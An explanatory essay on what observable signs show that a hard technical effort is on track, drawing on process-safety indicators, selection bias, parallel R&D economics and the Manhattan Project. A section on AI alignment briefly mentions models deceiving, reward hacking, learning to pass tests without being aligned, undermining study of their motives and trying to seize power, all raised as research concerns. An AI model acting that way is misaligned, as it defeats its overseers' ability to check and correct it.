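# Observable indicators that a civilization is on track to solve a hard technical problem

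## What counts as a sign of being on track

Organised efforts have solved some hard technical problems in time, solved others late and failed at the rest. An indicator of being on track is anything a person could have observed beforehand that should have changed their estimate of which outcome would occur. Obvious candidates include spending, the number of separate approaches people are trying, how freely they report errors, and whether outsiders check their results.

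A sign of being on track is something an observer can measure during an effort that helps predict whether it will succeed. In 1943 the United States was building factories for an atomic bomb without knowing that a bomb would work. In 1970 the World Health Organization was a few years into an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 1998 companies and governments were repairing software that would misread the year 2000. All three efforts reached their goal. A good sign would have been measurable at those dates, and the same measurement should have come out differently for the campaign against malaria, which failed, and for fusion power, which is decades late.

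### The problem and the deadline

A technical problem is hard when competent people at the time cannot be confident that the available means will be enough to solve it. They may lack the necessary knowledge, as with the atomic bomb. They may also have the knowledge but need to apply it on a huge scale, as with smallpox eradication, for which doctors already had a vaccine, and Y2K, for which programmers already knew how to fix two-digit dates.

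An effort is on track if, given the evidence available at the time, it has a high chance of producing a working solution before a deadline. An effort that is on track can still fail, and a badly run one can succeed by luck, so a single result never settles whether the earlier judgement was sound. The calendar fixed the deadline for repairing the year 2000 computer bug. More often, the deadline depends on something that can change, such as a rival's progress, so an effort can speed up and still fall behind.

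What an observer can measure depends on the kind of problem. People building something new can test parts of it as they go. People removing something harmful, such as a disease or a pollutant, can measure how much is left. Progress in preventing a failure is harder to track, because a period without failures may be due to either success or luck. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, discusses this difficulty at chemical plants and refineries, where catastrophic accidents are too rare at any one site for anyone to compute a meaningful rate. He advises moving back along the chain of events that lead to an accident, but only far enough to find something frequent enough to count, such as leaks.

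### Kinds of indicator

A leading indicator changes before anyone knows the outcome, as a barometer falls before rain. A lagging indicator changes with the outcome or after it, as puddles form once rain is falling. Only leading indicators help someone who still has time to act.

Indicators also differ in what they measure. When a child is learning a piano piece for a recital, the money her parents spend on lessons is an input indicator, which measures what people put in. Whether she slows down and repeats the bars she gets wrong is a process indicator, which measures how people do the work. How much of the piece she can play without a mistake is an outcome indicator, which measures the problem itself. This division is separate from the one between leading and lagging indicators. For example, her wrong notes a month before the recital are both an outcome indicator and a leading one.

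Where such an outcome indicator exists, it usually deserves more weight than inputs or process, since money and diligence can fail to produce results. Hopkins uses Chinese coal mines as an example. If the industry carried out more safety audits but the death rate stayed the same, nobody would conclude that safety had improved.

People use "leading" and "lagging" loosely. A plant can record the share of alarm tests it carries out on schedule, the share of alarms that fail those tests, and the number that fail in real use. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the British safety regulator HSE, defines leading indicators broadly enough to include the failed tests. Hopkins points out that the guide also equates lagging indicators with outcomes, which would make the failed tests lagging. Hopkins thinks the label matters little as long as the measure tracks the controls that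 prevent an accident. Most of the confusion goes away once the speaker names the outcome and its date.

Measuring the wrong thing is a more serious mistake. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, trips and vehicle accidents, and Hopkins points out that no one in the airline industry would judge air safety by how often staff get hurt. The refinery's "loss of containment" incidents, such as spills, rose from 399 to 607 over the two years to 2004. The official panel that investigated BP's refineries criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins objects that the panel itself counted leaks as lagging, though BP should have been watching them.

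Indicators also differ from warning signs, which AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) defines as events that increase concern about a risk. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was one. Such an event may spur people to act, but it isn't necessarily evidence about whether they will succeed.

### How far an indicator should move an estimate

An indicator's predictive validity is how well it separated later successes from later failures when someone checked it beforehand. As an invented example, suppose 30% of efforts at hard problems succeed, and a historian has examined ten successes and ten failures. Eight of the ten successes had generous funding, but so did six of the ten failures.

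If those proportions hold for 100 new efforts, 30 will succeed, 24 of them with generous funding, and 70 will fail, 42 of them with generous funding. Of the 66 generously funded efforts, 24 will succeed, or about 36%. Seeing generous funding therefore raises an observer's estimate of the chance of success by about six points, from 30% to 36%.

Suppose the historian also looked for independent review, meaning checks by people who have access to the evidence, do not answer to those they are checking, and can report what they find. Suppose it also appeared in eight of the ten successes, but in only two of the ten failures. By the same arithmetic, 24 of the 38 efforts with independent review would succeed, or about 63%.

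| Feature (invented data) | Successes with it | Failures with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success if present | Chance of success if absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generous funding | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.3 | 36% | 18% |
| Independent review | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 | 63% | 10% |

The likelihood ratio is how often a feature appears among successes divided by how often it appears among failures. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a 30% chance of success is odds of 3 to 7. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 12 to 7, which is a 63% chance (12/19).

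Generous funding is weak evidence of success, but its absence halves the odds of success (last column). Many plausible indicators may likewise be close to necessary but also common among failures, which makes them informative mainly when missing.

An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of several indicators only if the indicators are independent both among successes and among failures. Two such indicators, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the 30% to 87%. Real indicators tend to occur together, since political attention brings money and money brings staff, so an observer who counts each one separately counts much of the same evidence more than once.

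### Why successes alone mislead

A historian who studied only the ten successes would have found that eight had funding and eight had review, and could not have told which indicator was useful and which was nearly useless. This error is called selection on the outcome. When only successes are studied, features they share with failures can look like causes of success.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly studying only successes can mislead. Scholars of fast-growing economies had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had kept their labour unions weak, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation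 in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% in a broad sample of developing countries that included slow growers. In the broad sample, more repression went with slightly slower growth. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, which a comparison of two variables cannot do, but the famous cases had never been good evidence for it.

The East Asian result is more instructive because a regional specialist can select for growth without meaning to. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast growers. A list of great engineering projects is biased in the same way, since projects usually become famous because they succeeded.

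Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that data on "all countries" can be biased if the factor under study affected which countries survived. Records of attempts to solve technical problems can be biased in the same way if they leave out efforts that sponsors cancelled early and nobody wrote up.

Each success needs to be compared with a similar failure. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats the choice of comparison as crucial to judging whether a study is biased. The campaigns against smallpox and malaria make a useful pair because both were worldwide efforts against an infectious disease in overlapping decades. The smallpox campaign and a bankrupt software company would differ in so many ways that nobody could tell which differences mattered.

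Pairs of that quality are scarce, and with only a few of them, an irrelevant feature can look like a sign of success by luck. If there are five successes and five failures, and five of the ten cases share a feature unrelated to the result, at least four of those five will be successes about 10% of the time. A historian who tests twenty such features should expect about two to look this good. With ten successes and ten failures, and the feature in ten of the twenty cases, a split of at least eight to two in favor of the successes happens by luck only about 1% of the time, but ten good pairs are rarely available.

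Hindsight also distorts the evidence. People call a leader bold if they know the gamble paid off and reckless if they know it failed. Negligence law instead judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recommends the same rule for judging AI systems. By that rule, budgets, case counts and minutes dated before the result are better evidence of being on track than memoirs written after it.

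### When a measure becomes a target

An indicator that worked in the past can stop working once it has consequences, because people then have an incentive, Hopkins warns, to manage the measure instead of the thing it stands for. A manager whose pay depends on the number of staff trained can shorten the course, and one who has to close out audit findings can close them carelessly. Hopkins regards this as the special weakness of indicators that count activity. Managers can improve these numbers without lying, whereas understating a count of equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

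BP's Texas City site had this problem too. Safety made up 10% of the bonus formula for most of the workforce, compared with 50% for cutting costs, and was measured by recordable injuries. Three people died there in 2004, but the injury rate left out deaths and had improved so much that BP made an extra payment to everyone on the site that year.

An indicator with a good historical record may lose some of its value once a company or a government adopts it as a commitment. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Großmann cites an AI experiment in which stronger optimisation of a stand-in for the real goal at first improved performance on the real goal and then made it worse.

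### Why people ask this of AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It arises because developers train a modern model on a limited set of examples, preferences and principles instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model has to generalise to situations that were not in its training, and may end up competently pursuing the wrong goal.

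The problem may have a deadline: the arrival of AI systems so capable that people could not recover from losing control of them. Nobody knows when that would be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that the present path leads to such systems at all. The deadline may also be movable. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

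An observer therefore has to track both how close the deadline is and whether alignment will be ready, and indicators of one are easily mistaken for indicators of the other. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers what evidence would change their minds, and several pointed to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Task length measures how close the deadline is, but it provides little evidence about whether alignment will be ready.

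People also disagree about what it would mean to solve the alignment problem. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith defines it as building superintelligent AI agents and gaining the ability to safely use their main abilities, without AI systems seizing control along the way. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out stricter standards, such as safety that lasts forever or that holds for the most powerful systems physically possible. An effort could be on track to meet Carlsmith's standard but nowhere near meeting the stricter ones. Großmann argues that the work of keeping AI safe is never finished, because human values conflict and change.

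On any of these definitions, alignment is largely a problem of prevention, and the most direct outcome measure is unavailable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when failure could be catastrophic for civilisation. They have to study stand-ins, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research will contain undetected systematic errors because the work is hard to supervise.

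Michael Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, compares the response to alignment with the Apollo programme and sees little resemblance. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that any government-run project building very capable AI should continuously forecast whether it will solve alignment in time, so that it could stop if the answer were no. The project would track, among other evidence, whether methods for reducing deception and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted) keep working as models grow. These are partial outcome indicators, and they have no track record yet because no one knows whether alignment will be solved.

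## Theory: which problems yield to organised effort

With only a few comparable successes and failures to study, a historian can easily find a feature that separates them only by chance. Theory helps because researchers can use it to choose features before they look at the cases. Much of the relevant theory comes from economists who wanted to know why research succeeded in some fields and not in others.

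### When technology can fix a problem

Research has done far more to protect children from disease than to teach them to read, though scholars have studied both at length. In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson used this contrast in *Nature* to propose three rules for when a technology is likely to fix a social problem. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, sets them out much like this:

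- The technology largely embodies the link from cause to effect that connects the problem to its solution.
- People can judge its effects by criteria that few of them dispute.
- Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so a nurse can use it without understanding immunology. It works even in the American health system, which Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional" (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). Research on reading, by contrast, produces advice that schools have to turn into practice through training and incentives, and the best method depends on the setting.

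The benefits of vaccines are clear enough for doctors, parents, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to coordinate around them. People have objected to vaccines since the first one appeared, but improvements have tended to address the objections. By contrast, no method of teaching reading has won lasting, widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective over a century.

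Later vaccine researchers also built on the first vaccine, which came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago. Teaching has no comparable core to improve, and Nelson adds in the slides *The uneven evolution of human know-how* that imposing a tight routine on such work often makes it worse. When a problem doesn't fit the rules, Sarewitz advises describing research on it as exploration that could bring benefits only in the long run and may well fail.

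The rules suggest that an observer should look beyond budgets and check whether a method still works for people who did not invent it, whether rival experts agree on what would count as an improvement, and whether some standard design is getting measurably better.

It is less clear how well the rules predict success, since their main support is a single contrast between a success and a disappointment. Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to an unsolved problem, climate change, and concluded that research should focus on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then, solar panels have become far cheaper, while air capture still removes only a tiny fraction of emissions. But solar panels arguably fit the rules too, because they have a standard core and a price per watt that anyone can check. The rules are a weak indicator if two people can apply them and back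 different technologies.

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz tried to make the three rules more precise. They point out that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with no body of theory to guide him and no standard design to improve. They then propose a score in which experts rate a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula (3p² − 2p³, where p is the rating) pushes low ratings lower and high ratings higher. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three results.

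For example, they rate natural dyes in the nineteenth century at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The formula turns these into 0.104, 0.104 and 0.5, for an overall score of 0.18. Synthetic dyes, rated 0.8 on every rule, score 0.90. Synthetic dyes did win, but the raters knew that when they chose the numbers. The formula also gives a technology an overall score of zero if it scores zero on any rule, which fits badly with the example of Volta.

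Almudi and colleagues' second application is a better test because nobody knew the answer. Of five ways to store energy on a large scale, batteries scored highest at 0.50, followed by pumped hydropower at 0.36. Flywheels, compressed air and superconducting magnets all scored below 0.2. The researchers doubted that any of the five would solve the problem within a reasonable time, and considered batteries physically unfeasible at the necessary size. Utilities have since connected very large batteries to many grids, which fits the ranking better than it fits their doubts.

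### Running several approaches at once

When nobody can tell which solution will work, an organisation can pursue several at once. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, studied this choice in real projects and in a simulation. They counted approaches as parallel only if each was distinct and would complete the task on its own. Pursuing them together gives the organisation better information for its eventual choice and protects it if the favoured approach fails.

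The idea of running parallel projects came from RAND, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959), who later helped write the three rules, concluded that parallel projects are worthwhile when the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. His example was the wartime atomic bomb project. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, explains that Nelson recommended parallel work when there was too little time to try the alternatives one after another, but preferred to do more background research first when there was time to spare.

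*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells Nelson's 1961 example about a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds some number of prototypes at the same time, then finishes a good one if it has one.

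| Prototypes | Chance that at least one is good | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9m | 42.3 months | $146.2m |

Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the air force can often use the second to avoid finishing a poor design. If delay costs $1 million a month, three are best. Returns fall because an extra prototype helps only when all the others are poor, which happens 36% of the time for the third but only 22% for the fourth. RAND's researchers concluded that additional approaches quickly lose value beyond three or four, a finding Lenfle credits to Hitch and McKean's *The Economics of Defense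 in the Nuclear Age* (1960).

More than three or four parallel attempts can be worthwhile when each is unlikely to succeed, because returns then fall much more slowly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the tenth is worth about 91% as much as the first, and the hundredth about 37%. Scherer modelled a search in which each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and success brings in $25,000 a year for a couple of decades. If all the trials had to run at once, the most profitable number was 108. Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp.

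Scherer also criticises Nelson for ignoring sequential work. The air force could build one prototype and start another only if the first proved poor. With up to three tries, this would cost $80.4 million on average, less than any option in the table, but take 65.7 months. Sequential work also lets people learn from one test before designing the next. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) weighs this advantage against the speed of parallel testing. In Scherer's model of long shots, splitting the trials into two rounds gave most of the benefit of working in sequence.

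The number of approaches is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Four may be plenty for developing a fighter aircraft but far too few when each approach is unlikely to succeed. An observer also needs to know roughly how likely each approach is to work and how much harm delay would do, and needs some sign that managers drop weak approaches and reassign their resources as results come in.

### Approaches that fail together

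All these calculations assume that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If four independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%.

Suppose all four rely on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. Each still has a 30% chance of working overall if it has a 60% chance when the assumption is true. If the assumption is true, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. But the assumption is true only half the time, so the overall chance is about 49%.

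| Approaches, each with a 30% chance | Chance of at least one success if independent | Chance if all share the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

Two independent approaches are better than any number that rely on the same assumption. When one fault or false assumption defeats several supposedly separate approaches or safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

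The shared assumption also changes which new approach is worth funding. A fifth approach that relies on it would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point, while an independent approach with only a 10% chance of working would raise it by about five points. A funder who backs whichever proposal looks strongest on its own would therefore make the wrong choice.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI alignment, where developers hope to combine several imperfect techniques so that at least one works when others fail. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and using ten would be no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compared seven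 techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as developers refusing to accept a more expensive or less capable system for the sake of safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. This conclusion is theoretical, since nobody has measured how often the techniques fail together.

It is hard to tell from outside whether different approaches are independent. Scherer warns that a single organisation may run many trials but favour the same broad technical approach in all of them. Experiments with redundant software have shown that separate teams can also make the same mistakes. An observer can at least list the assumptions each approach depends on, then count how many approaches would remain if any one assumption were false.

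### Problems with a single critical attempt

Four attempts in sequence, each with an independent 30% chance, also give a 76% chance of success, but only if people can try again after each failure. If the first failure is final, the chance is 30%.

Preparing four designs in advance doesn't necessarily help. The 76% is the chance that at least one of them works, and people still have to pick the right one. Nelson's air force could fly its prototypes and compare them. If people can't safely test which designs work, they have to choose blindly, and the design they choose has only a 30% chance of working. Combining the designs would avoid the choice, but Dung and Mai note that some alignment techniques are hard to combine.

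Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, and he argues that a failure to align it could leave nobody able to try again. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the problem with operating a space probe. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. They had planned for errors, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction.

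NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours probably leaked past a valve, built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier missions had taught them a lot, but it wasn't enough to prevent the loss.

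In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith replies that almost anything can count as a critical attempt. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if the water is lethally poisoned, but that is so unlikely that it doesn't matter. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar conditions with lower stakes. AI developers could likewise catch weaker systems trying to seize power and learn from those failures. Carlsmith adds that people could try to prevent any single AI system from ever being able to take over the world, though preventing a group of systems from gaining that ability together would be harder.

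Most problems therefore allow some practice, and both sides agree that experiments on weaker AI systems are useful. They disagree about whether people will learn enough from these experiments before the critical attempt. Carlsmith concedes that practice could mislead if AI systems actively undermine attempts to learn about their motives. There may also be more than one critical attempt, as developers build increasingly powerful systems. If each of ten attempts had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten would succeed is only about 60%.

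One measurable indicator relevant to the dispute is how well results from safer conditions predict what happens in riskier ones. Researchers could test weaker models, write down what they expect a more capable one to do, and record how often they are right. They could also check whether their methods for correcting a system still work after something else has gone wrong.

Repeated attempts can also become less informative. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in 2025 defended a trial-and-error approach to aligning early versions of very capable AI, but warned that relying on the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that has learned to pass the tests without becoming aligned. A useful indicator would therefore be how many problems new tests find in models that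 already pass the old ones.

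## The Manhattan Project and its comparisons

Economists drew much of their theory of parallel research from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Politicians also cite it, usually to argue that enough money can solve a hard problem. In January 2009, for example, a bill in Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", with goals ranging from cheap biofuel to nuclear fusion. The House of Representatives rejected it that June by 256 votes to 172.

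### Spending

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), a Congressional Research Service study, compares the bomb project and the Apollo moon programme with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. Most people regard the energy research as less successful.

| Programme (costs in 2008 dollars) | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
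| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22bn | $4bn | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98bn | $7bn | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its height, 1975–80 | $40bn | $7bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118bn | $3bn | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research produced disappointing results despite receiving more total funding than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. At its height, it also received as much per year as Apollo and nearly twice as much as the Manhattan Project. The two successful projects exceeded it only in their shares of federal spending and GDP. A project's share of GDP measures how much a country is giving up for it, which may be a better sign of leaders' determination than the dollar amount.

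With only three cases, though, an irrelevant feature shared by exactly two of them has a one-in-three chance of matching the two successes.

Peak spending is also a leading indicator only if it comes before success. The bomb project's monthly accounts, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show that spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, eleven months before the first test. Annual spending fell from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also gives 1944 as the peak year. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946, which would be too late for a leading indicator. American GDP was roughly $220 billion in 1944, so the 0.4% figure holds up.

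Apollo's funding peaked in 1966, three years before the first moon landing. Both the Manhattan Project and Apollo were already spending less when they reached their goals, so their falling budgets were not a sign of trouble. Funding for energy research rose and fell similarly, but without a comparable success.

High spending can also mean that a problem has turned out to be harder than expected. The first estimate for the bomb was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1944 the project had spent $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much, and had not yet produced a bomb. Judged only by its cost overruns, it would have looked badly run. The total reached $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein calculates that about 80% of the money was spent on plants to produce the explosive material and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that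 designed the bombs.

Almost nobody outside the project could have judged whether it was on track. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it.

### Goals, threats and customers

Besides funding, the Congressional Research Service compared how clear each programme's goal was, how threatened people felt, and who would use the result. The bomb project and Apollo each had one concrete goal. Energy researchers had to diversify the country's energy supplies, produce something companies could sell, and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

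The threats also differed, since the bomb project was part of a war and Apollo was part of the Cold War, while the energy crisis was mainly an economic problem. But this criterion is hard to apply in advance, because political speeches at the time could make the energy crisis look like a comparable threat. In 1977 President Carter called it the greatest challenge Americans would face in their lifetimes, apart from preventing war.

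It is easier to check who the customer is. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon rocket and didn't need to make a profit from either, while energy technologies had to compete in a market. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that private companies considered too risky. The programme ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

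At the start of each programme, an observer could have asked whether anyone could write down a test that the finished product had to pass, and whether someone had promised to use it even if it was expensive. The answers would have been yes for the bomb and the moon landing, and mostly no for energy. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes also favour problems with agreed criteria of success. The clear goals, the government customer and the high spending as a share of GDP all occur in the same two programmes, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

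### How the parallel approaches worked out

Two materials could sustain the chain reaction needed for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and engineers had to separate it from uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and only about 1% heavier. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but engineers had to make it in nuclear reactors, and nobody had built a working reactor before December 1942.

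Lenfle describes how the project's leaders dealt with this uncertainty. By 1941 scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium. In May 1942 James Conant, a chemist who helped lead the research, argued against dropping any of the five routes to bomb material then under development. All five looked equally promising, and choosing too early might mean "betting on the slower horse".

General Leslie Groves took charge that September. In October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need, expecting an answer like "within 25 or 50 percent". They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so if it was 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He still had factories designed and built from very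 limited laboratory data, because he thought time mattered more than money.

Los Alamos, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, pursued several bomb designs. The favoured design was the gun, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another so that together they are large enough to explode. A small group worked on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Another small group studied the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

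The crisis began in April 1944, when Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium. It split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator, and so released more stray neutrons. These could start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium in a gun-type bomb had come fully together, and the bomb would melt or fizzle instead of exploding.

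The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when ordinary plutonium absorbs another neutron inside a reactor. No practical gun could fire fast enough to overcome the problem, and a plant to remove the plutonium-240 would have taken too long to build. After checking the measurements for three months, the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July.

Implosion was the only remaining way to use plutonium. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, called it "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one" in *Technical Review to August 1944*. The explosives had to squeeze the plutonium with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had ever done. In early tests on metal cylinders, jets of material shot ahead of the rest, and some people wondered whether the jets were optical illusions.

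The laboratory was already working on an alternative, implosion. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster implosion would work better and need less plutonium, and in October the laboratory's governing board decided to strengthen the implosion work. When the plutonium gun design failed nine months later, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. His staff settled the design by early 1945 and tested it successfully in the New Mexico desert on 16 July.

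By spring 1944 neither the electromagnetic nor the gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium was on schedule. In June Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected earlier but the Navy had continued to develop. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was enough to give the other plants better starting material. Groves ordered a factory with 21 copies of the Navy's experimental unit and gave the contractor 90 days to build it. By April 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. The extra plant cost about $16 million, less than 1% of the project's spending to the end of 1945.

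None of the three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, looked able to do the job in time on its own, and managers succeeded by combining them. In the simple theory of parallel approaches, by contrast, any one approach can do the whole job. Lenfle concludes that managers of very uncertain projects should expect to combine approaches and add new ones, not just choose among the original ones.

Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because it is the classic example of pursuing parallel approaches, so its success is only weak evidence that the strategy predicts success in general.

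### A progress report from June 1944

The first half of 1944 is the best test of which indicators would have been useful at the time. Spending was close to its peak, and Wellerstein finds that the workforce reached its maximum of about 125,000 that June. Judged by these input indicators, the project would have seemed to be at full strength, but a report on its technical progress would have been much gloomier.

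| Part of the project | What a report would have shown in June 1944 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic plant | Repeated operating problems | Became reliable that winter and produced weapon-grade uranium |
| Gaseous diffusion plant | No suitable barrier to filter the uranium gas | Started production in January 1945 |
| Plutonium reactors | Too few usable fuel slugs | Sent the first plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945 |
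| Plutonium gun | Successful firing tests, but alarming plutonium samples | Abandoned in July 1944 |
| Implosion | Severely uneven compression | Tested successfully in July 1945 |
| Uranium gun | Sound design, but far too little enriched uranium | Used on Hiroshima in August 1945 |

Routine management data would have looked bad as well. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month. One encouraging result came from a small experimental reactor at Los Alamos, which started up on 9 May. Physicists had predicted almost exactly how much uranium it would need, although they admitted that the accuracy was partly luck.

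In its history of the project, the US Department of Energy (2010) judges that only the most optimistic participants would have expected a useful bomb by August 1945. Groves was one of them. On 7 August 1944 he told the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, to expect a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945. He said implosion bombs could be ready between April and June 1945 if experiments went well. The uranium bomb was ready on time, and the implosion bomb was only a few weeks late.

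Outcome indicators usually deserve more weight than inputs, but for the Manhattan Project they would have pointed towards failure. The most obvious one, the amount of bomb material produced, stayed close to zero until the plants were nearly finished. Output doesn't rise steadily when a whole factory has to be built before anything can be made.

Listing the assumptions behind each route to a bomb would have given a better picture. The project still had plutonium and implosion if the engineers couldn't enrich enough uranium, and the uranium gun if implosion failed. Neither route looked certain to work in June 1944, but the project needed only one.

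Spare capacity also mattered. When operators started the first large Hanford reactor that September, its power began to fall after a few hours, and by the next evening it had shut down. Xenon, a by-product, was absorbing the neutrons. DuPont, which built the reactor, had installed many more fuel tubes than the design needed, even though some scientists complained that this was too cautious. Operators loaded the extra tubes with uranium and overcame the xenon. An observer could have seen those tubes in the plans before September, but they would have seemed wasteful.

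### The German uranium project

American leaders hurried because they feared a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and German physicists began studying its military uses the following year. The German project is a useful comparison because its scientists worked on the same physics during the same war, also for a government.

Wellerstein thinks German scientists understood the basic ideas fairly well, despite some errors, but never came close to building the industry needed to apply them. A spy would have found Germany somewhat behind the Manhattan Project in knowledge of physics but enormously behind in construction.

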